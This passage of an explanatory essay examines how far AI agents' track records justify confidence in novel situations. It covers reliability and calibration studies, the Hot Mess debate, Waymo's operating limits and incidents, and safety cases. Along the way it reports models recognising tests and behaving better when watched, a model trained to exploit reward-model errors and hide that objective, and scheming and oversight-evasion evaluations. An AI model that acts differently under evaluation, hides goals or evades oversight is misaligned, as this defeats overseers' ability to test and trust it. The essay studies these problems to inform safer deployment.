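Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

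On the tracker's leaderboard, the more accurate agents were nearly always the more reliable ones, with a correlation of about 0.92 between accuracy and overall reliability. Accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, and reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Ten more percentage points of accuracy went with about 0.026 more reliability, but the two scales measure different things, so it's hard to say whether reliability kept pace.

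Part of this correlation comes from how the score works. The predictability component compares the agent's stated confidence $c$ with its result $y$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The score is one minus the average of $(c-y)^2$. Consider an agent that claims 90% confidence on every task. If it succeeds on 30% of tasks, it scores

$$1-(0.3\times0.1^2+0.7\times0.9^2)=0.43.$$

If the agent later succeeds on 80% of tasks and still claims 90% confidence every time, it scores 0.83. Its score has almost doubled, even though it is no better at predicting which tasks it will fail. Scores on the leaderboard run from 0.43 to 0.84, so much of the improvement could have come from agents succeeding more often.

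The researchers therefore also report calibration and discrimination. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. The score is the chance that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The most accurate agent on the leaderboard scores only 0.54 overall for discrimination. It succeeds on about four tasks in five, but its stated confidence gives almost no indication of which tasks will fail.

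In this study, "predictability" refers to how well the agent forecasts its own success. An observer might still foresee the failures of an agent with a poor score, for example by noticing that it struggles with long spreadsheets. And a good score doesn't help anyone foresee what the agent will do, only whether it will succeed.

Consistency improved little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. The least accurate agent on the leaderboard has a fairly high consistency of 0.80 for its results because it fails regularly. An agent that succeeds about half the time has the lowest, at 0.55.

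The robustness results are the most relevant to premise 2, that good performance will carry over to novel situations. Most agents handled failing tools and changed data formats almost perfectly. Rewording the request caused more trouble, with agents keeping between 76% and 96% of their original accuracy. The agent with the best overall reliability kept 84%.

Rewording a request is about the mildest change a user could make, so these losses are surprising in agents that handle a broken tool without difficulty. Newer models generally handled rewording somewhat better. The researchers tested only changes they had thought of, and they caution that their changes to the environment represent only part of what agents meet in practice.

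Safety improved more clearly, with the newest models breaking the rules of the customer-service tasks much less often. Most violations were of low or moderate severity, and the most common was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

These findings come from two sets of tasks, and each model was tested in only one agent setup per set. The tracker stops at models from the first half of 2026, and results for later models may differ.

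### Agents that expect to succeed

Models that are better calibrated on GAIA and τ-bench may still be poorly calibrated on harder tasks. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which typically require changes to several files. A second agent built on the same model then read the finished work and estimated the probability that it was correct.

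| Model | Actual success rate | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% |

The reviewing agents could read the code but couldn't run it. That may excuse some uncertainty, but they should then have given more cautious estimates. Their discrimination was also poor, between 0.51 and 0.58.

Some agents estimated the chance of success before anyone had attempted the task. Gemini's estimates averaged 99%, but for all three models these early estimates separated successes from failures slightly better than those of reviewers who had read the solution. The differences were not statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. In one case, an agent correctly identified the main risk in advance and gave a 45% chance of success. After reading the solution,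 a reviewer raised the estimate to 82%, and the solution failed.

Watching the work in progress didn't help much either. Claude's confidence fell between the early and late stages of 97% of its tasks, but it fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. Three-quarters of the way through, its average estimate of its chance of success was 17%, below its real success rate.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models, but for GPT it lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions about equally. A simple statistical correction worked better, reducing the average gap between confidence and success from 42 percentage points to 1. But the correction has to be fitted to tasks whose results people already know, so it could be wrong for new tasks.

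In 87% of cases, the three models' forecasts before the work began agreed on whether the task would succeed. Only 13% of those shared forecasts were right, so an overseer who took agreement between these separately developed models as confirmation would usually have been misled.

The two studies are less contradictory than they seem. An agent that always reports about 80% confidence looks well calibrated on tasks where it succeeds 80% of the time and badly overconfident on tasks where it succeeds 25% of the time. Some of the recent improvement in calibration may therefore have come from accuracy rising closer to the confidence that models already reported. Newer models are much better programmers than these three, so they would probably look better calibrated on the same tasks even if they were no better at recognising their own mistakes.

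### Consistent and inconsistent errors

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI failures that are the same every time or failures that vary become more common as models improve and their tasks get harder. The aim was to understand how a very capable system would go wrong. It might steadily pursue an unintended goal, or it might be a "hot mess" whose errors serve no goal.

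They split a model's error into two parts. Bias is how far its average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their own average. With squared errors,

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Suppose the correct answer is 10, and a model answers 11 half the time and 15 the other half. Its average answer is 13, so the squared bias is $3^2=9$. Each answer is 2 away from the average, so the variance is $2^2=4$. The total error is $9+4=13$. Hägele and colleagues define *incoherence* as variance's share of the total error, which here is 4/13, or 31%.

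Now suppose a better model answers 10 half the time and 12 the other half. Its squared bias is 1, its variance is 1, and its error incoherence is 50%. The better model is closer to the truth and its answers vary less, yet its error incoherence is higher, because its bias has fallen faster than its variance.

The study covered Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all models from 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, programming tasks from SWE-bench, and questions about safety-related behaviour such as avoiding shutdown. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. They adapted the formula to each type of task. For programming, for example, they compared which tests the code passed on different attempts.

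Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned longer or took more actions, in every model and type of task. Models often reason longer on harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also split the answers to each question into those with longer and shorter reasoning than usual for that question. Accuracy was similar in both groups, but errors were considerably less consistent in the group with longer reasoning.

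Model size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as inconsistent as those of smaller models or more so, though that trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so they improved more at aiming for the lowest point than at reaching it reliably.

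Averaging several answers reduced the inconsistency, as it would for agent B. With o4-mini, the variance was roughly inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, while the bias stayed the same.

The difference between bias and scattered errors matters a lot when many copies of a system work at once. If the copies share a bias, they may all fail in the same way at the same moment, as Ariane's two guidance units did. If their errors are scattered, one copy can often catch another's mistake. People would then have more trouble foreseeing a particular failure, but could estimate the overall failure rate from past results as long as conditions stayed the same.

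### Criticism of the Hot Mess study

The study drew criticism within days. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, objects that "incoherence" suggests muddled behaviour, while the study measures only a ratio. By that measure, a system that almost never went wrong would count as highly incoherent if its few errors came mostly from variance rather than bias, and a broken model that gave the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent.

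The better model in the example above shows a serious problem with reading the ratio as a measure of unpredictability. To foresee a system's results, an observer needs to know how large its variance is, and variance that makes up a large share of a very small error may not matter.

RobertM also argues that the paper emphasised the experiments in which larger models were less coherent, even though most results showed no change or the opposite. He thinks none of the results justify conclusions about superintelligence. In particular, small models that can't follow a path to the lowest point are biased because they lack ability, which is very different from being capable and having the wrong goal.

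The researchers accepted part of this criticism. They replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing, especially in an accompanying blog post, overstated the results' implications. They changed the term to "error incoherence", and in the revised post they describe the relationship between intelligence and incoherent errors as inconsistent.

They defended the paper itself. Trends measured in small models have often continued in much larger ones, and one researcher expects such measurements to predict a superintelligence's errors better than thought experiments do. He also argues that it would be good news if variance accounted for a high share of those errors, because a system with an unintended goal would then not consistently pursue the same goal across copies and over time.

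That last argument works only if the measurements would reveal such a goal. RobertM points out that a deceptive system might look friendly and somewhat disorganised while people were measuring it. The researchers reply that a deceptive system's failures would show up as bias, because it would repeatedly cause the same unwanted outcome. This seems right for failures that people observe, but if a system misbehaves only after testing ends, the bias measured during testing would not reflect those failures.

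*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* challenges the result about longer reasoning. A short argument may support only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while longer arguments can make more of them look plausible. Errors would then vary more after long reasoning because of the question itself, regardless of the model. The comparison of shorter and longer reasoning on the same question doesn't rule this out.

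The criticism weakens the study's explanation more than its usefulness for forecasting. When an overseer sees that a model has reasoned for unusually long, they still have some reason to expect any error to be less repeatable, whatever the cause. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the single number may combine several kinds of failure with different causes and remedies, so a method that reduces one kind might not reduce the others.

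One reader's comment raises a problem for applying the measure more widely. In games such as poker, the best strategy is partly random, so an excellent player will act differently in identical situations. Varied behaviour in a more capable system therefore isn't always a defect. This doesn't affect the study's main results, because its multiple-choice and programming tasks had definite targets.

### What the trends can support about a superintelligence

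Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that a sufficiently capable model will automatically be reliable. They agree that a perfectly accurate model would be perfectly consistent, and could be perfectly calibrated by always claiming certainty. But they reply that present models are far from perfect and that researchers keep devising harder tests.

This reply is convincing for present models but weaker for a superintelligence, which might have almost perfect results on every test that people could set and mark. If $a$ is an agent's average success rate and $a$ is above one half, its consistency can't be lower than

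$$(2a-1)^2.$$

At 80% accuracy, consistency can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1. At 99% it must be at least 0.96, and at 99.9% at least 0.996. Extreme capability therefore makes results predictable on a fixed set of tasks, even though reliability has improved slowly so far.

But the bound covers only the tasks that were averaged, and it adds nothing to premise 1, that the system has done well where people have tried it. A superintelligence might err more often and less repeatably on work that is longer and harder than anything in the tests.

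The bound doesn't apply to actions either. An agent could reach the same result by a different route each time, and a system that knows more routes has more ways to surprise an observer. The larger models' lower consistency fits both this explanation and Vingean uncertainty, the combination of predictable results and unpredictable actions described earlier. The support is weak, though, because some of the variation came from numerical rounding rather than from better strategies.

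The studies show that capability and predictability need to be measured separately, because an improvement in one doesn't establish an improvement in the other. They don't show that the two must diverge. Across the tracker's agents, overall reliability rose with accuracy, and the Hot Mess study found no consistent effect of model size.

A model's predictability may depend as much on what its developers choose to work on as on its capability. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that calibration and safety improved more than consistency and discrimination because developers trained for them, though they can't confirm this without access to the companies' training methods. If they are right, consistency and discrimination may have improved slowly partly because developers put less effort into them, and extending the current trend would underestimate how predictable a future system could be.

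## What could justify confidence about untested conditions

Suppose an airline wants an AI agent to change bookings and issue refunds, and the developer's evidence is that "it passed 10,000 runs". That leaves out most of what the airline needs to know. A better claim would be:

> With 95% confidence, the agent refunds the wrong amount or changes the wrong booking in fewer than 0.03% of requests. This applies to written requests in English about existing bookings, in the same mix as the airline received from March to May, with the current versions of the model and the booking system. If a request falls outside these conditions, the agent changes nothing and passes it to staff.

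The 0.03% comes from the 3/n rule, so it depends on the runs being independent. If a volcanic eruption grounds every flight and thousands of customers make requests that nobody made in the spring, the 0.03% no longer applies. But the airline may still be able to rely on the last sentence. For that, it needs to know only that the agent recognises strange requests and stops, not that it handles them well. The 10,000 ordinary runs are no evidence that the agent does this.

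Engineers use *assurance* to mean confidence, justified by evidence and argument, that a system will behave acceptably in stated conditions. Developers can increase it by adding several kinds of support to the system's track record.

### Restricting use to stated conditions

The simplest approach is to keep the system out of untested conditions. For self-driving vehicles, these limits are formally called the *operational design domain*. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines it as the operating conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function". These can include weather, location, time of day and type of road.

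According to the University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, developers must show that the vehicle drives safely within these conditions, that it detects when they no longer hold, and that it then reaches a safe state, for example by handing control to a human driver. If developers can't show this, they may have to narrow the conditions further.

The robotaxi company Waymo publishes its safety record along with the conditions it covers. By December 2025 its cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. They had been in about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with about 38 expected for human drivers over the same distance. The comparison covers only surface streets, not freeways. It also leaves out Atlanta, where the cars had not yet driven enough miles for a statistically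 significant result. Waymo's newer figures, which run to June 2026 and include Atlanta, show 95% fewer such crashes over 270 million miles.

Waymo's cars did less well on freeways. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports 11 incidents between October 1 and November 9, 2026 in which Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes. No one was hurt. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips across the country while it worked on a solution. Waymo had already recalled thousands of cars because some had driven past ramp-closure signs into construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

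The record on surface streets was still correct, but it had never been evidence about closed freeway lanes. Waymo had stated which conditions its figures covered, so anyone reading them could have seen that. Leaving the freeways also removed the danger before anyone had fixed the software.

However, a map can't define every condition. A road crew can close a lane that was open an hour earlier, so the restriction also depends on how well the car itself detects such changes.

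Restrictions are harder still to apply to a general system. iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*, which summarises an international standard on operational design domains, notes that the domain of a fully automated (level 5) vehicle is unlimited. The domain of a superintelligence in general use would be almost unlimited too. Its overseers could restrict its actions instead, perhaps by letting it propose designs but not build anything. This would help, although a design can still behave in unexpected ways after people build it. The tighter the restrictions, the less the superintelligence could do of the new work people wanted it for.

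### Noticing novelty and asking for help

If people can't keep a system out of novel situations, they might train it to notice them. Plaut builds a research programme on this idea in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*.

His argument starts with a robot that has learned to make coffee on an uncluttered worktop. One day there is a vase in the way. Breaking the vase could be bad, harmless or even desirable, and the robot's training is compatible with all three. Its developers could add vases to the training, but they can't add everything, and the robot will keep encountering objects and circumstances that didn't exist when they trained it. The robot also won't learn what people want done about the vase by getting better at making coffee.

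Someone has to supply the missing information, but people can't watch every action of every system, and an AI supervisor may misjudge new situations too. Plaut concludes that the system itself should recognise when it is uncertain, ask for help, and act cautiously until help arrives.

The earlier bound on failure rates shows how much this could achieve. As before, $q$ is the share of real cases that are novel, and $n$ is the number of clean test runs. Let $d$ be the share of novel cases that the system notices and hands over, and $s$ the chance that handing one over causes a failure anyway. Ignoring false alarms, the bound becomes

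$$p_{\text{use}} \leq (1-q)\,\frac{3}{n} + q\,\big[(1-d) + d\,s\big].$$

With 10,000 clean runs and 1% novel cases, the bound was 1.03%. If the system notices 90% of the novel cases and handing them over is always safe, the bound falls to 0.13%. A million more ordinary test runs could not have lowered it that far. If 5% of handovers go wrong, the bound rises to about 0.17%, still well below 1.03%.

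False alarms are a problem too. If the system also hands over 2% of familiar cases, then out of 10,000 cases its staff will receive about 90 novel ones and 198 familiar ones, and they may start approving requests without looking closely.

The main difficulty is estimating $d$. Developers can measure how often a system detects the unusual cases they have invented, but cases they failed to imagine may be harder to detect. The 90% figure is also a reliability claim, so it too holds only under certain operating conditions.

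Plaut and his colleagues tested the idea in CoinRun, the game in which an agent learned to run to the right instead of fetching the coin. The agent could hand control to a mentor for the rest of a level. Several sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking for help at random. Plaut suspects those methods were designed for more obvious changes than a small yellow coin in a new place.

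Two simple rules worked best, though only moderately well. Under the first, the agent asked for help whenever its confidence in its next move was low. Under the second, it asked with a fixed probability at every step, which works because an agent that has missed the coin stays in the level longer and so will probably ask eventually. But if the agent did damage on its way to the wall, the second rule would often bring help too late.

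Results for language models are more encouraging. Plaut's team gave 12 models 144 tasks that involved using software tools, and told them to quit if they couldn't rule out harmful consequences or needed more information. On a scale from 0 to 3, their average safety score rose by 0.40 and their average helpfulness score fell by only 0.03. This fits with the Anthropic experiment in which a model gave up an impossible task once it knew it could do so without penalty. Plaut notes that the instructions may have helped by reminding the models about safety, rather than by giving them the option to quit. Another limitation is that a language model assigned the scores.

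There is a mathematical version of the argument as well. Imagine an agent with two buttons, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to none. If nothing distinguishes the buttons, no amount of intelligence can guarantee the right choice, and trial and error could cost everything on the first try. With a mentor, a guarantee becomes possible. Let $R_T$ be how far the agent's total reward after $T$ steps is expected to fall short of the mentor's, and $Q_T$ the number of times it has asked for help. Plaut and his colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, there is an algorithm for which

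$$\frac{R_T}{T} \to 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{Q_T}{T} \to 0.$$

In other words, the agent ends up doing almost as well as the mentor, and asks less and less often.

The most important assumption is that lessons from one situation carry over to similar ones, and that the agent can measure similarity perfectly, which Plaut calls unrealistic. A related theorem doesn't require a mentor, but it does require a safe fallback action. It also assumes that the results of acting don't suddenly become much worse as situations get less familiar, which would have been false for Ariane's guidance software.

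A more general objection is that the system may not notice it is in trouble, as happened with KataGo and Claude Mythos 5. A system with a goal its developers would reject might also avoid asking for help. Plaut accepts this and says his approach is meant to help train a system to be cooperative, not to detect an uncooperative one.

Caution can also be dangerous. On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars were designed to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes sent a request for confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day. So many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve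 if remote staff handle each car separately.

Novel situations often affect many systems at once, so plans based on average demand can fail when people need them. Suppose 1,000 agents each ask for help once a day and each answer takes five minutes. Four people on duty around the clock could handle the resulting 83 or so hours of work if the requests were spread through the day. If all 1,000 agents ask within the same hour, those four people can answer only 48 requests in that hour.

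Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they would act more decisively. The change is probably right for power cuts, but it also makes the cars less cautious in any situation they classify as a power cut.

### Harsher tests, and models that recognise them

Broader testing turns novel situations into tested ones, which reduces $q$. It can be very effective when developers vary the right thing. In CoinRun, for example, moving the coin in 2% of levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. For an agent that handles refunds, developers could simulate a strike, a currency crisis or contradictory instructions from two managers.

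But a test is evidence about real use only if the system behaves the same way in both. A language model that can recognise a test may behave differently when tested. Being tested is then one of the conditions that affect its behaviour, so every deployment is a distribution shift, even if the tasks are identical.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured how well models can distinguish tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from the two. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. A human comparison group scored 0.92. Both were better at recognising tests of agents than tests in ordinary chat.

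Recognising a test can change what a model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 not to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking rules. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the trained model mentioned more often that it was being tested, and further experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. Part of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

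Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, by making harmful actions seem acceptable. This may have happened in Anthropic's simulated hacking exercises. In such cases, the test may overstate the danger.

Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and recognises a share $r$ of them. Only the others provide evidence about its behaviour in real use, so the bound after $n$ clean runs is about

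$$\frac{3}{(1-r)\,n}.$$

If the model recognises 90% of 10,000 tests, the bound is 0.3% instead of 0.03%. If it recognises all of them, there is no bound. The 0.3% bound is valid only if the unrecognised tests are typical of real use, and they might be the easy ones.

Developers can make tests more realistic or build them from records of real work. This should help for a while, but a more capable model will presumably be better at spotting the remaining differences between tests and real use. Some tests can't be fully realistic, because nobody would let an agent control a real power station just to test it.

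### Proof and the model of the world

A mathematical proof like CompCert's avoids the sampling problem, as long as its assumptions hold. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach from programs to what an AI system does in the world. In this proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, a verifier then proves that the system meets the specification, or bounds the probability that it does.

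For example, suppose an AI system controls the gates of a dam, and the water must never rise above 99 metres. In the world model, inflow can raise the level by at most 0.5 metres an hour, and fully open gates lower it by at least 0.6 metres an hour before counting inflow. The system may set the gates however it likes unless an hourly check finds the water at 98 metres or higher, in which case it must keep them fully open until the next check.

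If the water starts below 98 metres, it can't pass 98.5. If it is below 98 at one check, it can rise at most half a metre before the next, and if it is between 98 and 98.5, the open gates make it fall. The proof doesn't depend on how the AI system makes its decisions, so it would hold even for a superintelligence and for rainfall patterns that have never occurred.

The proof doesn't hold if a landslide drops into the reservoir or a tree jams the gates, because the world model includes neither. An AI system might also find a way to affect the water without using the gates. The system can still face novel situations, but these now correspond to mistakes or omissions in the world model, which people can at least look for.

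For broader tasks, both the world model and the specification become much harder to write. A dam has one water level to track, but nobody has an equation for whether care home residents are being treated well. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that Guaranteed Safe AI makes the problem unnecessarily hard by modelling both how the system acts and how the world responds, when forecasting whether the result will be acceptable could be enough. That is a fair point about ordinary uses, but a forecast is weaker than a proof, which matters for a system that could do irreversible damage.

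### Evidence from inside the system

Developers can also look inside a system for the mechanism behind its good performance. Even the probabilities a language model assigns to its possible answers contain useful information. Plaut's team gave 15 models multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability that each model gave to its chosen answer. In models trained for chat, these probabilities were poorly calibrated, however capable the model was. But they did help to predict which answers were right, and they did so better in more capable models. (A model that gives 0.9 to every right answer and 0.8 to every wrong one is badly calibrated, yet an observer can separate the two perfectly.)

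Goals are harder to find than uncertainty. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit known errors in the reward models that score AI answers, and to hide that it was doing so. They asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams could study the model's internals and its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not find it. This is good evidence that inside access helps, although the training data may have helped as much as the internals. The teams also knew there was something to find.

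Evidence from a model's internal activity can also partly make up for the model recognising tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model said it suspected a test in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor. When researchers suppressed some of the internal activity associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. This let them estimate how much its good behaviour depended on knowing it was being tested.

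Such methods don't always reveal much, as Anthropic found when it examined its models after the 2026 incidents. Researchers also have to learn what an internal signal means from situations they already understand, so they need evidence that it generalises, just as they do with behaviour. For example, they might identify a pattern that appears whenever a model lies in their experiments, but a superintelligence in a new situation might mislead people without producing that pattern.

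### Staged deployment

Since tests differ from real use, developers can deploy a system gradually. The airline might let its agent handle 1% of requests for a month, check the results, and then expand. This gives developers evidence from real use and limits the damage from early mistakes.

Waymo's experience shows both sides of this. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision at an intersection after a car followed a police officer's directions and the officer was then temporarily obstructed. A test designer might easily overlook that sequence. Waymo finished updating its software by November 6, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

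The same article reports a less successful repair, which suggests that developers may not understand a failure even after seeing it. Waymo's cars had passed stopped school buses, and in late 2025 the company released an update to prevent this. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update, and the US road-safety regulator is now investigating whether the update failed.

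Staged deployment depends on someone noticing failures early. If reviewers notice each failure with an independent probability of 5%, an average of 20 failures will occur by the time they notice one. That may be tolerable for small refunds, which the airline can correct afterwards. But if a single failure could be catastrophic, people would learn of it too late even with perfect monitoring. People also have to act in time on what they see, which the Army's Patriot office failed to do before the attack on Dhahran.

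Expanding an agent's use gradually may not introduce new situations gradually. Going from handling 1% of an airline's refund requests to handling all of them mostly gives the agent more of the same work. Access to the airline's bank accounts or a much more capable model would give it new options, and each such change calls for new evidence. A superintelligence's most important new options may be ones its overseers don't realise it has, so they wouldn't know that they needed new evidence.

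### Making failures foreseeable

All these methods aim to prevent or limit failures. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* proposes that developers should also aim to make failures foreseeable, and put this ahead of average performance. A less accurate system can be the better choice if people know when not to use it.

The main tool is an *assessor*, a separate model that predicts from the features of a task whether the main system will succeed. In one experiment, researchers built an assessor for several versions of GPT-3 that were reformatting data. They rejected every task that the assessor gave less than a 1% chance of success, which avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers.

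A more ambitious assessor, called ADeLe, rates tasks on 18 scales, such as how much knowledge or quantitative reasoning they require. It then predicts how a given language model will do. Its scores for telling successes from failures, averaged over 15 models, are especially relevant here because the researchers also tried it on kinds of task that it had not been trained on:

| Information the assessor uses | Familiar kinds of task | New kinds of task |
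|---|---|---|
| Ratings on the 18 scales | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| A numerical summary of the task's wording | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| The full text, read by a fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 |

With the 18 scales, the assessor lost little of its accuracy on new kinds of task and stayed well calibrated. This is some of the best evidence that people can foresee a system's failures in conditions they haven't tried. It probably worked because the scales describe what makes tasks hard in general, so a new kind of task can often be described as a new mixture of familiar demands.

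The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o and o1, and the new tasks still came from existing test collections with known answers. This kind of assessor also predicts whether an answer will be correct, not whether an agent will do something harmful while producing it. Its predictions could be wrong for a task that is difficult in some way the 18 scales don't measure.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes experiments in which ordinary users predicted an AI system's successes about as accurately as someone who always said 50%. Their average squared error was about 0.25, compared with 0.15 for a calibrated predictor. Users tended to judge the AI as they would a person, so one mistake on an easy question made them distrust it, and one success on a hard question made them trust it too much.

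The paper suggests changing systems to suit these expectations, for example by penalising errors on easy tasks more heavily in training. Failures would then occur more often where people already look for them. This seems sensible for present systems, but nobody yet knows how much performance developers would have to give up for a large gain in predictability.

### How a safety case joins the evidence

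A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Industries such as nuclear power have used them for decades. The author starts with the main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives the evidence for each. For the refund agent, part of a safety case might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
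|---|---|---|
| Familiar requests rarely go wrong | 10,000 runs without a failure | Real requests resemble those in the runs |
| The agent notices most unfamiliar requests | It handed over 270 of 300 strange requests written by staff | Real surprises are as easy to notice as invented ones |
| Handing over a request is safe | Staff answered within ten minutes in a trial | Customers won't all need help at once |
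| Good behaviour in tests continues in use | A month of closely checked work with real customers | The agent didn't behave differently because it was being checked |

The last column is the most useful because it shows critics where to look. An employee who remembers the last strike could challenge the third assumption at once.

The assumptions also limit the overall confidence. If each of the four has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four are true is

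$$0.95^4 \approx 0.81.$$

The bound of 0.13% on the agent's failure rate then applies with a probability of only about 81%, and the remaining 19% matters far more than another decimal place in the bound. (The agent might still perform well if an assumption is false, but the argument would no longer show it.)

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, presents a safety case for a much more serious risk. The risk is scheming, in which a model knowingly and secretly pursues a goal that its developers don't intend. The main claim is that a model is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm this way. This depends on a smaller claim, that successful scheming requires the ability to reason about how to avoid oversight and the ability to reason about the model's own situation. The researchers built five tests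 of the first ability and 11 of the second, and none of the models they tested showed a worrying level of either.

This argument doesn't require anyone to predict which goals a model would pursue in a new situation, because those goals matter much less if the model lacks the abilities needed to act on them. It therefore avoids the problem that models with different goals can have the same track record. It was a reasonable argument for the models of early 2025.

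The argument also depends on assumptions that anyone can examine. The tests must measure abilities that scheming requires, they must be no harder than actual scheming, and the models must have been trying to pass. The conclusion applies only to the models tested and others no more capable, so developers have to repeat the tests for each new generation. A superintelligence would pass them easily, so the argument would provide no support for confidence in its behavior.

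People writing a safety case can also end up just collecting favourable evidence. Nancy Leveson found that, for almost every accident she examined, someone had calculated in advance that it wouldn't happen. A table like the one above helps only if independent people with enough time and access try to find its flaws.

### When the system is more capable than its assessors

Evaluators can usually tell in the end whether a present system's answer was right. If a system is much more capable than they are, they may be unable to grade its hardest work. They can still count the failures they notice, but the failure rate they measure will then be too low by an unknown amount. Assessors like ADeLe would have the same problem, because they learn from graded results.

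Asking for help also works differently when the agent is more capable than its mentor. Plaut's theorem guarantees that the agent learns to do nearly as well as its mentor, which is useful when the mentor is an expert surgeon and the agent is a new robot. For a superintelligence with a human mentor, that means only roughly human performance, and following the mentor could be a mistake in a situation the mentor doesn't understand. A superintelligence would still have good reason to ask about the vase, because people are the authority on what they want, but it might have less reason to ask them how to build a reactor.

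A situation could also be novel to the overseers but not to the superintelligence, which might have worked through it thoroughly in its own reasoning before they had thought of it. The superintelligence would then not be uncertain, so a rule requiring it to stop when uncertain would not apply, even though the overseers had no idea what to expect.

Proof is a better source of confidence, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A superintelligence could write a proof too long for any person to read, and a small program could check every step. People would still have to decide whether the specification described what they wanted and whether the world model left anything out. The superintelligence could help them decide, but they would then be relying on the judgement they were trying to assess.

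People could use other AI systems as assessors, and may well have to. Judging work is often easier than doing it, so a somewhat weaker system that people had better reason to trust might be enough. But they would also need evidence that this system is reliable in novel situations.

Each time overseers extend a system's use to a new situation, they could first write down what they expect it to do, and afterwards check whether they were right. This record would be more direct evidence about novel situations than a count of successes, because it would show how well the overseers predicted the system's behavior in situations that were new at the time. If they made 100 such forecasts and all came true, then by the 3/n rule they could be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of their forecasts about similar extensions would be wrong. That confidence would still depend on the next extension being similar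 to the last hundred, and on the overseers being able to tell what the system had actually done.
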